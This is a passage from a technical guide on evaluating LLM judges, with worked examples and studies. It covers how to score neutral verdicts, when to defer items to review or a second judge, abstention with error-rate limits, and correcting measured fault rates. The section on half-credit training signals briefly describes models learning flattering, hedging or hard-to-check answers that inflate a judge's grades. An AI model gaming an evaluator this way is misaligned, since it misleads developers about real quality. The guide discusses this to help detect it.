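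Half credit also assumes that half of the neutral summaries are faulty, but here 10% are. A weight of 0.1 would give a rate of 15.3%, matching the perfect reviewer's, but it wouldn't show which summaries are faulty. Half credit makes more sense when the middle answer means "partly", since the average then describes how well the summaries did rather than how many failed. It also suits ties between two models, because giving each model half a win favours neither.

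### What dropping items does to the population

Dropping the neutral answers means measuring the share of faulty summaries only among those this judge found easy, rather than among all summaries. In the example, the base rate happens to stay at 10%, because the judge was neutral on 24% of both the faulty and the sound summaries. But the remaining cases are easier, so Youden's J rises from 0.62 to 0.82 even though the judge hasn't improved.

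Dropping neutral answers usually changes the base rate too. If the judge answered neutral for evidence from 1.0 to 2.0 instead of 0.5 to 1.5, dropping those answers would remove 34% of the faulty summaries and 14% of the sound ones, and the base rate among the rest would be 7.8%. Dropping them also skews comparisons between models, because a model with subtle faults will have more of them dropped than a model with obvious faults, and will look better as a result.

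Medical researchers face the same problem with unclear test results. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* examines a breast cancer test that uses cells drawn through a needle. The test's sensitivity (recall) was 97.0% when suspect results were left out and 84.8% under the worst-case scoring. Leaving out suspect results also lowered the share of patients with cancer from 60.8% to 58.8%, so these results must have been more common among patients with cancer than among those without it.

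*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends reporting positive, indeterminate and negative results separately. It also describes a cautious way to estimate accuracy, called "intention to diagnose", which counts every indeterminate result as a miss if the patient has the disease and as a false alarm if not. In the summary example, this combines the lower recall of one scoring rule (69%) with the higher false positive rate of the other (31%), so J falls to 0.38. *Large Language Models Meet Gynecologic Ultrasound* applies this approach to ChatGPT's classifications of 300 masses near the womb, then repeats the analysis without the inconclusive answers. It is good practice to report both results, because the difference between them shows how much of the judge's apparent accuracy comes from not answering.

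Intention to diagnose can assess a judge but can't score new summaries, because someone has to know the correct answer to count each neutral answer as a false positive or a false negative. It also penalizes a judge too heavily when a competent reviewer handles its neutral answers.

How to treat a neutral answer also depends on why the judge gave it. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* treats an uninterpretable result, such as a blurred scan, much like a missing one, but an intermediate result as valid information about the patient. By analogy, the company could drop a summary if a random database fault cut off its article, but it should keep one that the judge read in full and found doubtful. If long articles are cut off more often and their summaries contain more errors, dropping the cut-off cases would also distort the rate.

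### Deciding what to defer

A reviewer would remove most of these difficulties, but reviews cost money. The rule for when they are worth it goes back to the engineer C. K. Chow, who published it in 1970. Let p be the probability that an item is positive and c the cost of a review that always finds the right answer. With C_FP and C_FN as before, the expected cost of each action is:

- say yes: (1 − p) × C_FP
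- say no: p × C_FN
- defer: c

Saying yes costs no more than a review when (1 − p) × C_FP is at most c, and saying no costs no more when p × C_FN is at most c. Rearranging gives the rule:

- say yes if p ≥ 1 − c/C_FP
- say no if p ≤ c/C_FN
- defer if p is between the two.

When both errors cost 1, the limits are c and 1 − c, as in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020). *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) covers the general case with unequal costs.

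Suppose a miss costs 9 and a false alarm costs 1. A neutral summary in the example has a 10% chance of being faulty. Counting it as negative costs 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 on average, and counting it as positive costs 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Reviewing it is therefore better than either scoring rule if a review costs less than 0.9. If a review costs 0.5, the company should accept a "yes" when the chance of a fault, p, is at least 50%, accept a "no" when p is at most 5.6%, and send the rest to review. In the example, p is 53% for a "yes", 10% for a neutral answer and 1% for a "no", so the company should review only the neutral summaries. This lowers the total cost for the 1,000 summaries from about 340 to 244, of which 121 is for reviews.

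If a review costs only 0.4, the upper limit rises to 60%. The company should then also review the "yes" answers, because almost half of them are wrong. So answers that aren't labelled neutral can also be worth deferring.

The example is the best case for review, because with these losses for a miss and a false alarm, a 10% chance is exactly where the two scoring rules are equally bad. If a miss were only as bad as a false alarm, counting a neutral summary as negative would have an expected loss of only 0.1, and few reviews would have a loss that small. Deferral also gains nothing when a positive verdict only sends the summary to an editor, because a false alarm then leads to one review, and flagging and deferring are the same action. Deferral is useful when a positive verdict has a more serious consequence, such as withdrawing an article.

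Real reviewers make mistakes, which increase the expected loss from a review. If an editor misses one in ten of the faulty summaries in the neutral group, the expected loss rises by 0.1 × 0.1 × 9 = 0.09 per item.

The rule also needs good values of p. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, which they never are in practice, and favours methods that choose two points on the ROC curve. The objection is less serious for a judge with three answers, because the company can estimate p for each answer from labelled examples and only has to know which side of each limit it falls on. The judge's stated confidence would be a poor substitute for these estimates.

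Deferral also requires the judge to use the neutral option. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) tested nine models as graders. Seven of them abstained on at most 0.51% of answers, while physicians abstained more often as questions got harder.

### Passing doubtful items to a second judge

A stronger model is usually a cheaper reviewer than a person. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, tested this with JEV, a commercial judge that returns a probability for each answer and no text. They sent a comparison to GPT-6 when JEV's highest probability was below a threshold fixed in advance. This happened for 31% of 1,610 new pairs of answers. The combination was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much.

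How much money is saved by sending only some pairs to a second judge depends on the material. JEV sent the second judge 25% of the pairs from RewardBench but 65% of those from JudgeBench, which has harder questions about mathematics, code and logic. In a later live test on two new sets of pairs, it sent 74%. The two judges together matched GPT-6's accuracy but saved only a quarter of the fee.

Setting the threshold requires labelled examples from the new task, and it is easy to set badly with only a few. When Li, Miao and colleagues picked thresholds from about 100 labels using the best estimate of accuracy, the risk of losing more than two points was about 45%. Using a cautious lower estimate instead cut that risk to about 5%.

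Confident errors never reach the second judge. JEV's confidence was less informative when the worse answer was written more elaborately. On long prose with no reference text, every language model tested performed close to chance but was still confident. For the news company, a plausible invented detail in a fluent summary might go undetected.

### Higher agreement on fewer items

Allowing a judge to leave items out usually makes the remaining verdicts look better. In one test with a furniture shop's search data, a language model saw a query and two products and had to say which was more relevant. People's ratings of the products supplied the right answers. The model judged 1,000 pairs under four conditions:

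| Method | Pairs with a verdict | Verdicts that matched people's |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 100% | 75.1% |
| "Neither" allowed when not confident | 17.1% | 85.4% |
| Forced choice, kept only if the same product won in both orders | 65.8% | 88.0% |
| "Neither" allowed, and the same product had to win in both orders | 11.9% | 90.8% |

The write-up labels its two columns recall and precision, but the recall column measures coverage, the share of items that receive a verdict. Giving the judge the option to say "neither" raised agreement by ten points but removed 83% of the verdicts. Checking both orders of each pair gave higher agreement than the "neither" option and kept almost four times as many pairs.

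A rough calculation suggests why, assuming that the runs used the same pairs and the model's choices didn't change. Forced choice gave about 751 right verdicts. The model would have got about 605 of the 829 pairs it called "neither" right under forced choice, or 73%. That is hardly worse than its overall result, so the "neither" option discarded mostly right verdicts. The order check removed 342 pairs, of which the model had got about 172 right, or 50%, which is no better than guessing.

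Under the "neither" prompt, the model had to assume that neither product was more relevant "unless given compelling evidence", so a less demanding prompt might have kept more pairs. Still, the test shows why an evaluator should look at the verdicts that the neutral option removes as well as those that remain.

*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) used disagreement between votes to decide when to withhold a verdict. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, predicted from screenshots which of two versions of a web page had won a real A/B test, an experiment that shows each version to some of the visitors. It voted 16 to 20 times per test, with the screenshot order balanced. The system gave a verdict only if the gap between the two sides was at least 60% of the votes, such as 16 against 4.

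On 330 tests, Cohen's kappa was 0.14 when the judge had to answer every test and 0.29 when it answered 49% of them. Many of the recorded winners were unreliable, because 44% of the labels came from tests without a statistically significant result. On only the tests with significant results, kappa rose from 0.11 to 0.31, but with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.56. Stricter rules did not raise kappa further. When all the votes had to agree, the judge answered 25% of the tests with a kappa of 0.27.

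Dooskin then checked the strictest rule on 109 tests not used to develop it. The judge answered 30% of them, close to the predicted share, but kappa on those 33 answers was −0.10. It predicted a win for the original page six times and was wrong each time, and it missed both tests that the original page won. A reliable result needed about 140 answers, so the check was inconclusive. The 0.29 also came from a different rule, which used the most promising of four thresholds compared after the fact. The improvement is therefore a hypothesis that still needs a proper test. The company that ran the study sells the judge.

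The check also shows how much deferral can change the mix of tests that are scored. The new version of the page won 94% of the 33 tests that the judge answered, compared with 76% in the full catalogue. The judge was right on 76% of those 33 tests, less than the 94% it would have scored by always choosing the new version.

Repeating the vote couldn't reveal these errors. The judge's unanimous verdicts were the same in an earlier run for all 31 tests the two runs shared. A second judge might not have helped much either. Panels of Gemini 3 Flash and the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.74, but each agreed with the real outcomes at only about 0.2. Judges that share mistaken ideas about what makes a good web page can be unanimous and wrong. The items they disagree on are worth deferring, but their agreement is weak evidence that the rest are right.

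### A limit on the error rate of accepted verdicts

A more formal approach sets a maximum error rate first and then lets the judge answer as many items as that rate allows. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, applied this to judges that decided whether answers to factual questions were correct. The method has three steps:

1. The judge answers from its own knowledge. If its uncertainty, calculated from the probabilities of "true" and "false", is below a threshold, the system accepts the verdict.
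2. Otherwise, the system searches the web and the judge tries again with the results. A second threshold decides whether to accept the new verdict.
3. If the judge is still too uncertain, it abstains.

The method chooses the thresholds using a set of labelled examples. For each pair of thresholds, it counts the accepted verdicts and the errors among them, then calculates a 95% upper confidence limit on the true error rate. Suppose one pair accepts 500 verdicts, of which 80 are wrong. The observed error rate is 16% and the upper limit is about 19%, so the pair meets a target of 20%. With 90 errors, the limit would be about 21% and the pair would fail. Among the pairs that pass, the method picks the one that accepts the most verdicts.

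When a judge is uncertain because it lacks information, supplying the information is much better than leaving the item out. With a target of 20%, Qwen3-8B judging its own answers to Natural Questions, a question set, accepted 7% of the items without search and 82% when it searched before abstaining. On HotpotQA, another question set, search raised the share accepted from 5% to 74%, while asking the judge to check its first verdict without new evidence raised it only to 7%.

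Under a strict maximum error rate of 5%, the same judge accepted only 12% of the items on the easiest set and almost none on the other three.

The guarantee also applies only to thresholds chosen in advance, but the method searches through many pairs of thresholds and keeps the best, which favours pairs that happened to do well on the labelled examples. Badshah and colleagues offer a stricter version that allows for the search. At the 20% target, it reduces coverage from 82% to 5% on Natural Questions and from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA. They use the simpler version because its average error rates stayed at or below the target in every setting. The averages are over 100 random splits of the data, so they don't show how often a single split exceeded the target.

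The guarantee covers all accepted verdicts together, which could mislead a team looking for rare faults. In the summary example, 67 of the judge's 758 "yes" or "no" answers were wrong, an error rate of 8.8%, but 47% of its flags were false alarms. A team that acts on flags should calculate the limit for the "yes" answers alone.

The limit also depends on accurate labels. In the main experiments, another language model produced them by comparing each answer with a reference. When answers instead had to match the reference's exact wording, correct answers phrased differently counted as wrong, so coverage for one judge at a 15% target fell from 56% to zero. The company would also have to recalibrate after changing the judge, the task or the model under test. But average error rates were still within the targets after about three months, when most of the top search results had changed.

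### Two kinds of "indeterminate"

A neutral answer is sometimes correct, as it was for the conflicting claims in Xu's test. In *CliniCARE-Bench*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents investigate 750 cases in real hospital records. The agents could answer "yes", "no", "indeterminate: lack of data" or "indeterminate: medically ambiguous".

One question is whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The answer depends on creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood. If nobody measured it after the scan, the correct verdict is "lack of data", and more records might settle the case. If the patient was already on long-term dialysis, the measurements exist but the usual thresholds don't apply, so the case is "medically ambiguous" and needs an expert.

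An agent gets credit only for the exact verdict. Choosing the wrong kind of "indeterminate" counts as an error, just as "yes" would. That is reasonable when the two answers lead to different actions, but it treats a cautious mistake like a dangerous one. Chatrath and colleagues therefore also report two rates that ignore the difference between the two kinds:

- over-commitment, the share of truly indeterminate cases that got a "yes" or "no"
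- over-abstention, the share of cases with a definite answer that got an "indeterminate".

Across 16 systems, accuracy ranged from 65.3% to 76.1%, over-commitment from 21.3% to 55.3%, and over-abstention from 7.3% to 16.5%. Every system had a higher rate of over-commitment than of over-abstention, and Chatrath and colleagues conclude that all of them abstain too little.

The published rates imply that 150 cases were indeterminate and 600 had a definite answer. Claude Opus 5 wrongly gave a definite answer on 32.0% of the 150 (48 cases) and wrongly abstained on 10.5% of the 600 (63 cases). Seven of the 16 systems wrongly abstained in more cases than they wrongly gave a definite answer. Encouraging these systems to abstain more often would not be enough, because many of their abstentions are on cases that have a definite answer. Reporting both error rates with their counts shows this problem,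 whereas a single accuracy figure would hide it.

The reference verdicts also have limits. Three language models produced most of them by majority vote, and two of the three, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were themselves being tested. Clinicians who checked a sample agreed with 64 of 70 verdicts, but they worked from the models' reports instead of searching the records themselves.

### Half credit as a training signal

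Some developers use an LLM judge's verdicts to train a model. The judge checks each answer against a list of criteria, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, Cole (2026) argues that such judges should score each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1 instead of only pass or fail.

In this argument, each verdict comes from comparing a hidden score with a cut-off. Suppose the pass mark is 1.0 and two answers score 0.4 and 1.2. If training moves every score 1.5 times as far from the pass mark, they become 0.1 and 1.3. The first answer still fails and the second still passes, so the verdicts stay the same even though the first answer got worse. With a second cut-off at 0.2 separating fail from neutral, the first answer's verdict would drop from neutral (0.5) to fail (0).

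Under the assumption that the scores follow a normal distribution, a second cut-off reveals every stretch of this kind. If the mean is μ, the standard deviation is σ and the cut-off is τ, the share of answers above the cut-off satisfies

z(share above τ) = (μ − τ) / σ.

With one cut-off, the pass rate gives one equation with two unknowns, the mean and the spread, so many combinations of them produce the same pass rate. Two fixed cut-offs, which create three grades, give two equations and determine both unknowns. A fourth or fifth grade isn't needed to find them.

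Cole tested the idea with a judge that applied seven criteria to answers to mathematics and science problems. Artificially stretching the scores on one criterion at a time in each subject gave 14 cases. The change was visible in all 14 with three grades, but in none with pass or fail. With 1,024 answers and a stretch of 1.5 times, a statistical test would detect the change at least 96.5% of the time. That figure is optimistic, because the test uses the exact distributions before and after the change. The model of the scores also fitted the mathematics and science data only roughly, and it failed on a set of medical conversations. The cut-offs drifted during training, although the proof requires them to stay fixed.

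Three grades still miss changes within a grade, such as an answer that gets worse but keeps its 0.5. They also miss a change that raises the grades on all the criteria together in the same pattern as a real improvement. A confident, flattering style might do this if it makes the judge rate everything in the answer higher. In one constructed example, two versions of a model had identical grades on all seven criteria, but their predicted accuracy differed by 18 percentage points. Even a continuous score would not separate them, so Cole recommends checking gains against outside evidence, such as known correct answers. A search for completely invisible changes of this kind found none that had arisen naturally in training.

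The results support storing the middle grade more strongly than rewarding it, because the experiments compare what a judge can detect with two grades and with three, not how models turn out when trained on each. A developer could keep all three grades for monitoring and still reward only a full pass. Half credit can also encourage hedging, since a model with a 40% chance of fully meeting a criterion would score higher on average with a safe partial answer worth 0.5. The middle grade also has to mean "partly met", because if the judge also gives 0.5 when it can't tell, training will reward answers that are hard to check.

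## Testing the options on labelled examples and reporting the result

The rules for scoring or deferring a neutral answer need figures that the judge can't supply: the share of its neutral answers that are truly positive (q), its recall and its false positive rate. The news company has to get them from labelled summaries, in this order:

1. Write down what the verdicts are for, and how many false alarms one miss is worth.
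2. Run the judge on a batch like the ones it will face, and draw summaries for labelling from each of its answers, including the neutral one.
3. Have two people label these summaries without seeing the judge's answers.
4. Make a table with one row for each answer option, plus a row for answers that the code couldn't read.
5. Use part of the labelled summaries to choose the wording and the scoring rule.
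6. Freeze the judge model, the prompt and the scoring rule, then measure the error rates once on the rest.

### Labelling enough neutral answers

A random sample is a slow way to learn about neutral answers. Among 100 random summaries, about 24 would have a neutral answer and only two or three of those would be faulty. The company learns more by labelling the same number from each answer:

| Judge's answer | Summaries in the batch | Labelled | Faulty among the labelled | Each label represents |
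|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 129 | 100 | 53 | 1.29 summaries |
| Neutral | 242 | 100 | 10 | 2.42 summaries |
| No | 629 | 100 | 1 | 6.29 summaries |

Without the weights in the last column, recall with only "yes" counted would come out at 83% (53 out of 64) instead of 69% (68.4 out of 98.9), the true figure in the example. The false positive rate would come out at 20% instead of 7%.

The least certain figure is the single faulty summary in the "no" row, because it represents more than six faulty summaries. If the labellers had happened to find three, the estimated recall would be 61%. A team that cares most about misses should therefore label more summaries from the "no" row, even though nearly all of them will be sound.

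The weighted counts also give the rate of faulty summaries in this batch, 9.9% (98.9 in 1,000), without anyone having to decide whether "neutral" means yes or no. As an estimate for the wider stream of summaries, this rate has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points either way, compared with 3.4 for 300 labels drawn at random.

A verdict on each summary does need a scoring rule, and so the company needs q. A simple 95% interval comes from adding two positives and two negatives to the counts before applying the usual formula, an adjustment that Lee and colleagues adapt for their own intervals. If 10% of the labelled neutral answers are faulty, the result is:

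| Neutral answers labelled | Faulty | 95% interval for q |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 2–32% |
| 50 | 5 | 4–22% |
| 100 | 10 | 5–18% |
| 200 | 20 | 7–15% |

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold for counting neutral as positive is 50%, and 20 labels are enough to choose a scoring rule. For F1, the threshold in the example is 30%, so 20 labels are too few but 50 are enough. For F2, the threshold is 13%, and it would take about 500 labels to show that a q of 10% is below it. Few teams would find that many labels worth paying for, since the two scoring rules differ by only 0.05 in F2.

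Finding no faulty summaries in a small sample is also weak evidence. If all 20 labelled neutral answers were sound, q could still be as high as 19%.

### Choosing on one part and measuring on the rest

Suppose the company tries ten wordings on summaries that include 50 faulty ones, and each wording has a true recall of 69%. Some will look better than others by chance. If the ten results were independent, the highest measured recall would average about 79%. The real exaggeration would be smaller because all the wordings are tested on the same summaries, but the highest score would still be too high. Collot and colleagues likewise advise using separate labels to tune a judge's cut-off.

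Both parts need enough summaries with each answer. Summaries of the same article should all go into the same part, since otherwise a wording that suits that article would get credit for it twice.

The best scoring rule can depend on the wording. A stricter wording can move faulty summaries from "yes" to "neutral", which raises q and may change how the company should score the neutral group. The company therefore has to remake the table from step 4 for every wording.

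The company also needs to decide how to handle unreadable answers before the final measurement. A judge may return an empty reply, two letters or a paragraph of reasoning cut off before the verdict. Code that treats anything other than "A" as negative will silently count all of these summaries as sound. Rerunning unreadable answers once is reasonable, as long as the company counts them and follows the same procedure when the judge is in use.

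After freezing everything, the company measures once on the second part of the labelled examples. If the result is disappointing and the company changes the prompt, it has used that part for tuning, and the next measurement needs labels that no one has used yet.

### What forces a retest

The labels describe the summaries, not the judge, so they survive some changes but not others.

| What changed | What is out of date | What to do |
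|---|---|---|
| Judge model, including a new version under the same name | All the judge's error rates | Run the new judge on the stored labelled summaries |
| Wording, number or order of the options | All the judge's error rates | Run the new prompt on the same summaries, and relabel them if the definition changed |
| Texts, such as another model's summaries or longer articles | Possibly the error rates, as well as q and precision | Label a fresh sample |
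| Base rate only | q and precision | Recalculate them from recall, the false positive rate and the judge's share of neutral answers in each class |

One shortcut when using a judge on new texts is to check only that its accuracy is about the same as before. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested this shortcut for formulas that convert a judge's score into a probability. They fitted each formula on one task and applied it to another, making 1,176 such transfers across 13 judges and eight subject areas.

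The gap in accuracy between the two tasks was a poor predictor of whether the formula still worked. The correlation was 0.25 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55), and only 0.09 for a second text generator. Transfers with identical gaps could have opposite results. A small gap doesn't show that the old formula is right, although a large one can show that it is wrong. The study concerns probabilities, but the same is likely true of yes-or-no error rates, since accuracy can stay level while false alarms replace misses.

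### Correcting the reported rate

Once the company knows the judge's error rates, it can estimate the true rate in later batches without labelling them. The formula reverses the one for the measured rate:

true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate).

Epidemiologists have used it since Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978. In the running example, both ways of scoring neutral return the same answer:

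| Neutral counts as | Observed rate | False positive rate | Recall | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 12.9% | 6.7% | 69% | 6.2 / 62.3 = 10% |
| Positive | 37.1% | 30.9% | 93% | 6.2 / 62.1 = 10% |

The corrected rates have to match here because the error rates come from the same 1,000 summaries. But if 20% of the summaries in the next batch were faulty, the judge would report 19.1% under one scoring and 43.3% under the other, and the formula would correct both to 20%.

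The corrected rate is less certain than the observed one. If f is the false positive rate, r is recall, p is the observed rate and θ is the corrected rate, then

variance of θ = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² r(1 − r)/m₁] / (r − f)²,

where n is the number of summaries judged, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of sound and faulty summaries with labels. The first term is the chance variation in the batch, and the other two come from not knowing the error rates exactly. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. Lee and colleagues make small adjustments for limited samples, again by adding a few successes and failures to the counts.

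With 100 sound and 100 faulty labelled summaries, the adjusted interval runs from 0.3% to 17% if neutral counts as negative and from 0% to 22% if it counts as positive. Most of that width comes from the false positive rate, because sound summaries make up 90% of the batch and a small mistake about them matters a lot. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend splitting the labels unevenly, in a ratio of

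m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √(f / (1 − r)).

In the example, that means labelling about three sound summaries for every faulty one, which narrows the interval to between 2% and 17%. The paper suggests labelling about ten of each kind first to get rough error rates for the formula.

In their simulations with 200 labels, the interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while the ordinary interval around the uncorrected rate almost never did. The intervals were also reliable on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

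Lee and colleagues mention that about 200 labels can narrow the interval to under ten points. That figure comes from an unusually easy case, in which the observed rate of 30% equals the judge's false positive rate. The corrected rate is then zero, and the half of the interval below zero is cut off. The company will probably need more than 200 labels.

### When the judge adds little to the labels

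If people have to label 200 summaries anyway, the company could just report the share of those that are faulty. Lee and colleagues work out when using the judge gives a better estimate, assuming an unlimited supply of judged items and the same number of human labels for both methods. For a judge that is equally accurate on both classes, J has to be at least 0.71 when the true rate is 50%. When the true rate is 10%, the judge has to be right on about 93% of each class. None of the seven judges they tested was good enough on Chatbot Arena, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

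There are better ways to combine labels and verdicts when the labelled summaries are a random part of the batch. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare the correction with prediction-powered inference (PPI). PPI takes the judge's rate on the unlabelled items and subtracts the average amount by which the judge exceeded people on the labelled ones. A tuned version, PPI++, starts instead from people's rate and adds only a fraction of what the judge contributes:

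estimate = people's rate + λ × (judge's rate on unlabelled items − judge's rate on labelled items).

The fraction λ is larger when the judge tracks people's labels closely. For 200 random labels out of the 1,000 summaries, with neutral counted as negative, their formulas give these margins:

| Method | 95% margin around 10% |
|---|---|
| People's labels alone | ± 4.2 points |
| Rate correction | ± 7.2 points |
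| PPI | ± 4.8 points |
| PPI++, with λ = 0.4 | ± 3.6 points |

The rate correction is much worse than using the labels alone, and even the best method is only modestly better. Chen and colleagues prove that PPI has a smaller variance than the rate correction in large samples of this kind.

The advantage depends on the labels coming from the batch itself. Suppose the company reuses its old labels on the batch in which 20% of the summaries are faulty. PPI would give 16.2%, PPI++ 12.5%, and multiplying the number of each answer by its old share of faults 13.3%. The rate correction still gives 20%, because it relies only on recall and the false positive rate. This is Lee and colleagues' main argument for the correction. It is therefore the better choice with old labels, provided that the judge still makes errors at the same rates, while PPI++ is better with fresh random labels.

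### Several categories

The same idea works when people as well as the judge use more than two categories. Suppose the editors sort summaries into clear faults, debatable cases and sound ones, and labelled examples show how the judge answers each kind:

| Judge's answer | Clear faults | Debatable | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80% | 30% | 5% |
| Neutral | 15% | 50% | 15% |
| No | 5% | 20% | 80% |

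If a batch contains 5% clear faults, 15% debatable cases and 80% sound summaries, the judge will answer "yes" to 12.5%, "neutral" to 20.25% and "no" to 67.25%. The correction runs this calculation backwards. Each row gives one equation, such as

0.80 × clear faults + 0.30 × debatable + 0.05 × sound = 12.5%,

and solving the three together returns 5%, 15% and 80%. In matrix form, the table's inverse multiplied by the judge's answer shares gives the true shares. This fails if two columns are the same, since the judge then can't tell those categories apart.

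Lee and colleagues tried the method on 1,000 simulated conference papers. There were six grades, from "strong reject" to "strong accept", and the judge favoured the middle ones. Lee and colleagues used 200 labelled papers to estimate the table.

| Grade | True number | Judge's number | Corrected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong reject | 50 | 39.8 | 53.7 |
| Reject | 150 | 127.1 | 149.9 |
| Weak reject | 300 | 321.6 | 279.9 |
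| Weak accept | 250 | 311.7 | 264.5 |
| Accept | 200 | 156.5 | 195.0 |
| Strong accept | 50 | 43.2 | 57.0 |

The corrected counts were closer to the truth than the judge's own for five of the six grades, though only barely for "weak reject", and slightly further from it for "strong accept". They also varied more between runs, with a standard error of 11.8 papers for "weak reject" compared with 3.4 for the judge's own count. A six-grade table has 30 separate shares to estimate, and only about ten of the 200 labelled papers would be strong rejects. Lee and colleagues suggest merging rare categories or assuming that the judge's grade is never off by more than one or so.

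### When the error rates do not carry over

Suppose the company's next model makes subtler mistakes, and the judge catches only 50% of them instead of 69%. The true rate of unsupported claims is 10% for the old model and 12% for the new one, but the judge flags 12.9% of the old model's summaries and 11.9% of the new one's. Correcting both figures with the judge's error rates on the old model gives 10% and 8.3%. The worse model already looked better before the correction, and dividing by J, which is less than 1, widens its apparent lead from 1 to 1.7 percentage points.

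In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found such a reversal in real data. Two judges marked the answers that two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, gave to questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. The table gives J for each model's answers.

| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3's answers | J on Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
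| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

The gaps were small enough to be due to chance in mathematics but not in biology, where Mistral Large may have judged Gemma 3's answers no better than by guessing. Using one set of error rates for both models in biology led to the conclusion, with high confidence, that the better model was worse. In Fiedler's simulations, when J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, correcting both with the same error rates gave results further from the truth than the raw verdicts.

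Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference in J between models, all with confidence intervals. The models need separate corrections if the interval for the difference excludes zero, but sharing error rates may still be unsafe even if it includes zero. This check requires labelled examples from every model, so sharing error rates saves less labelling than intended.

The company should compare recall and the false positive rate separately, because J can be the same even when both differ. In the running example, J is 0.62 whether neutral counts as negative or positive, but the false positive rate is 7% when it counts as negative and 31% when it counts as positive. If a judge had the first set of error rates on one model's summaries and the second set on another's, J would be the same for both models. Correcting the second model's result with the first model's error rates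 would then turn a true rate of 10% into an estimate of 49%.

Teams often have to assume that a judge's error rates on labelled examples also hold for other examples. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to decide whether pairs of comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On labelled pairs, the judge had a recall of 61 out of 70 and a true negative rate of 91 out of 94. The study used these figures to correct the similarity rates for 65,704 pairs. These included pairs of two human comments, although the labelled set had none. The study rightly describes the assumption that the same error rates apply to human pairs as plausible but untested.

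Its intervals are a good model for others. Comments on the same paper tend to be similar, so the study drew whole papers at random, with repeats, to see how much the result varied. It also varied the judge's error rates within the range the labels allowed. That range can be wide, since three errors in 94 are compatible with a false positive rate from about 1% to 9%.

### Choosing between judges

Collot and colleagues recommend choosing between candidate judges by balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the true negative rate. Balanced accuracy equals (J + 1)/2, so it has the same advantages as J and ranks judges in the same order, but it runs from 0 to 1, and guessing scores 0.5. With more than two categories, it is the average of the recall for each category.

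The test used 100,000 simulated cases, each with three judges and five models whose true violation rates lay between 1% and 50%. The best judge was the one that ordered the most pairs of models correctly.

| Measure | How often it picked the best judge | Average loss in ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 3.3 points |
| F1 averaged over both classes | 70.7% | 4.9 points |
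| Accuracy | 67.5% | 6.7 points |
| F1 | 61.7% | 9.4 points |

Adding labels helped up to about 1,000 or 2,000, and beyond that the choice of measure mattered more. The simulation drew each judge's recall and false positive rate at random between 0 and 1, so half of the judges were worse than guessing. In practice, candidate judges usually have more similar rates, so the differences between measures may be smaller.

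Balanced accuracy also ignores the noise that false alarms add. In one of Collot and colleagues' own examples, 200 of 1,000 items are positive. Judge A catches 50 of them with 20 false alarms, and judge B catches 40 with none. A has the higher J (0.225 compared with 0.20), and they call it the better judge. But how easily an evaluator can tell two models apart depends on

J / √(p(1 − p)),

where p is the share of items that the judge flags and the square root measures the random variation in its verdicts. This ratio is 0.88 for A and 1.02 for B. To detect the same small difference between models at that base rate, A would need about a third more items than B. In their example with 83 violations, where A had much the higher J, the ratios are 1.55 and 1.53, which is practically a tie.

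Balanced accuracy is still a good first filter, particularly when the base rate is unknown or varies a lot between models. Precision matters more when people read every flag, a flag has a serious consequence, the behaviour is rare, or the result has to support a lower bound on a failure rate.

The safest method is to work out how many misses and false alarms to expect from each judge at the base rate in use, and compare the total harm from those errors. Collot and colleagues also want the labelled set to include answers from several models, since a judge may favour text from its own model family.

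### When the reference labels are doubtful

Everything so far assumes that people's labels are correct, but small labelling errors can distort the results badly when positives are rare. Suppose people find all 100 faulty summaries but also mark 2% of the 900 sound ones as faulty, so that 118 summaries are labelled faulty. If the judge treats the 18 mislabelled summaries like any other sound ones, its measured recall falls from 69% to about 60%. If it makes the same mistakes as the labellers and flags all 18, its measured recall rises to 74%.

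Having a second person label the examples, then discussing the disagreements, will remove many such errors. Some disagreements will remain because both answers are reasonable. If 50 neutral summaries include 5 that are clearly faulty, 35 that are clearly sound and 10 in dispute, q is between 10% and 30%, before allowing for sampling error. Reporting that range is more honest than hiding it by having a third person decide the disputed cases.

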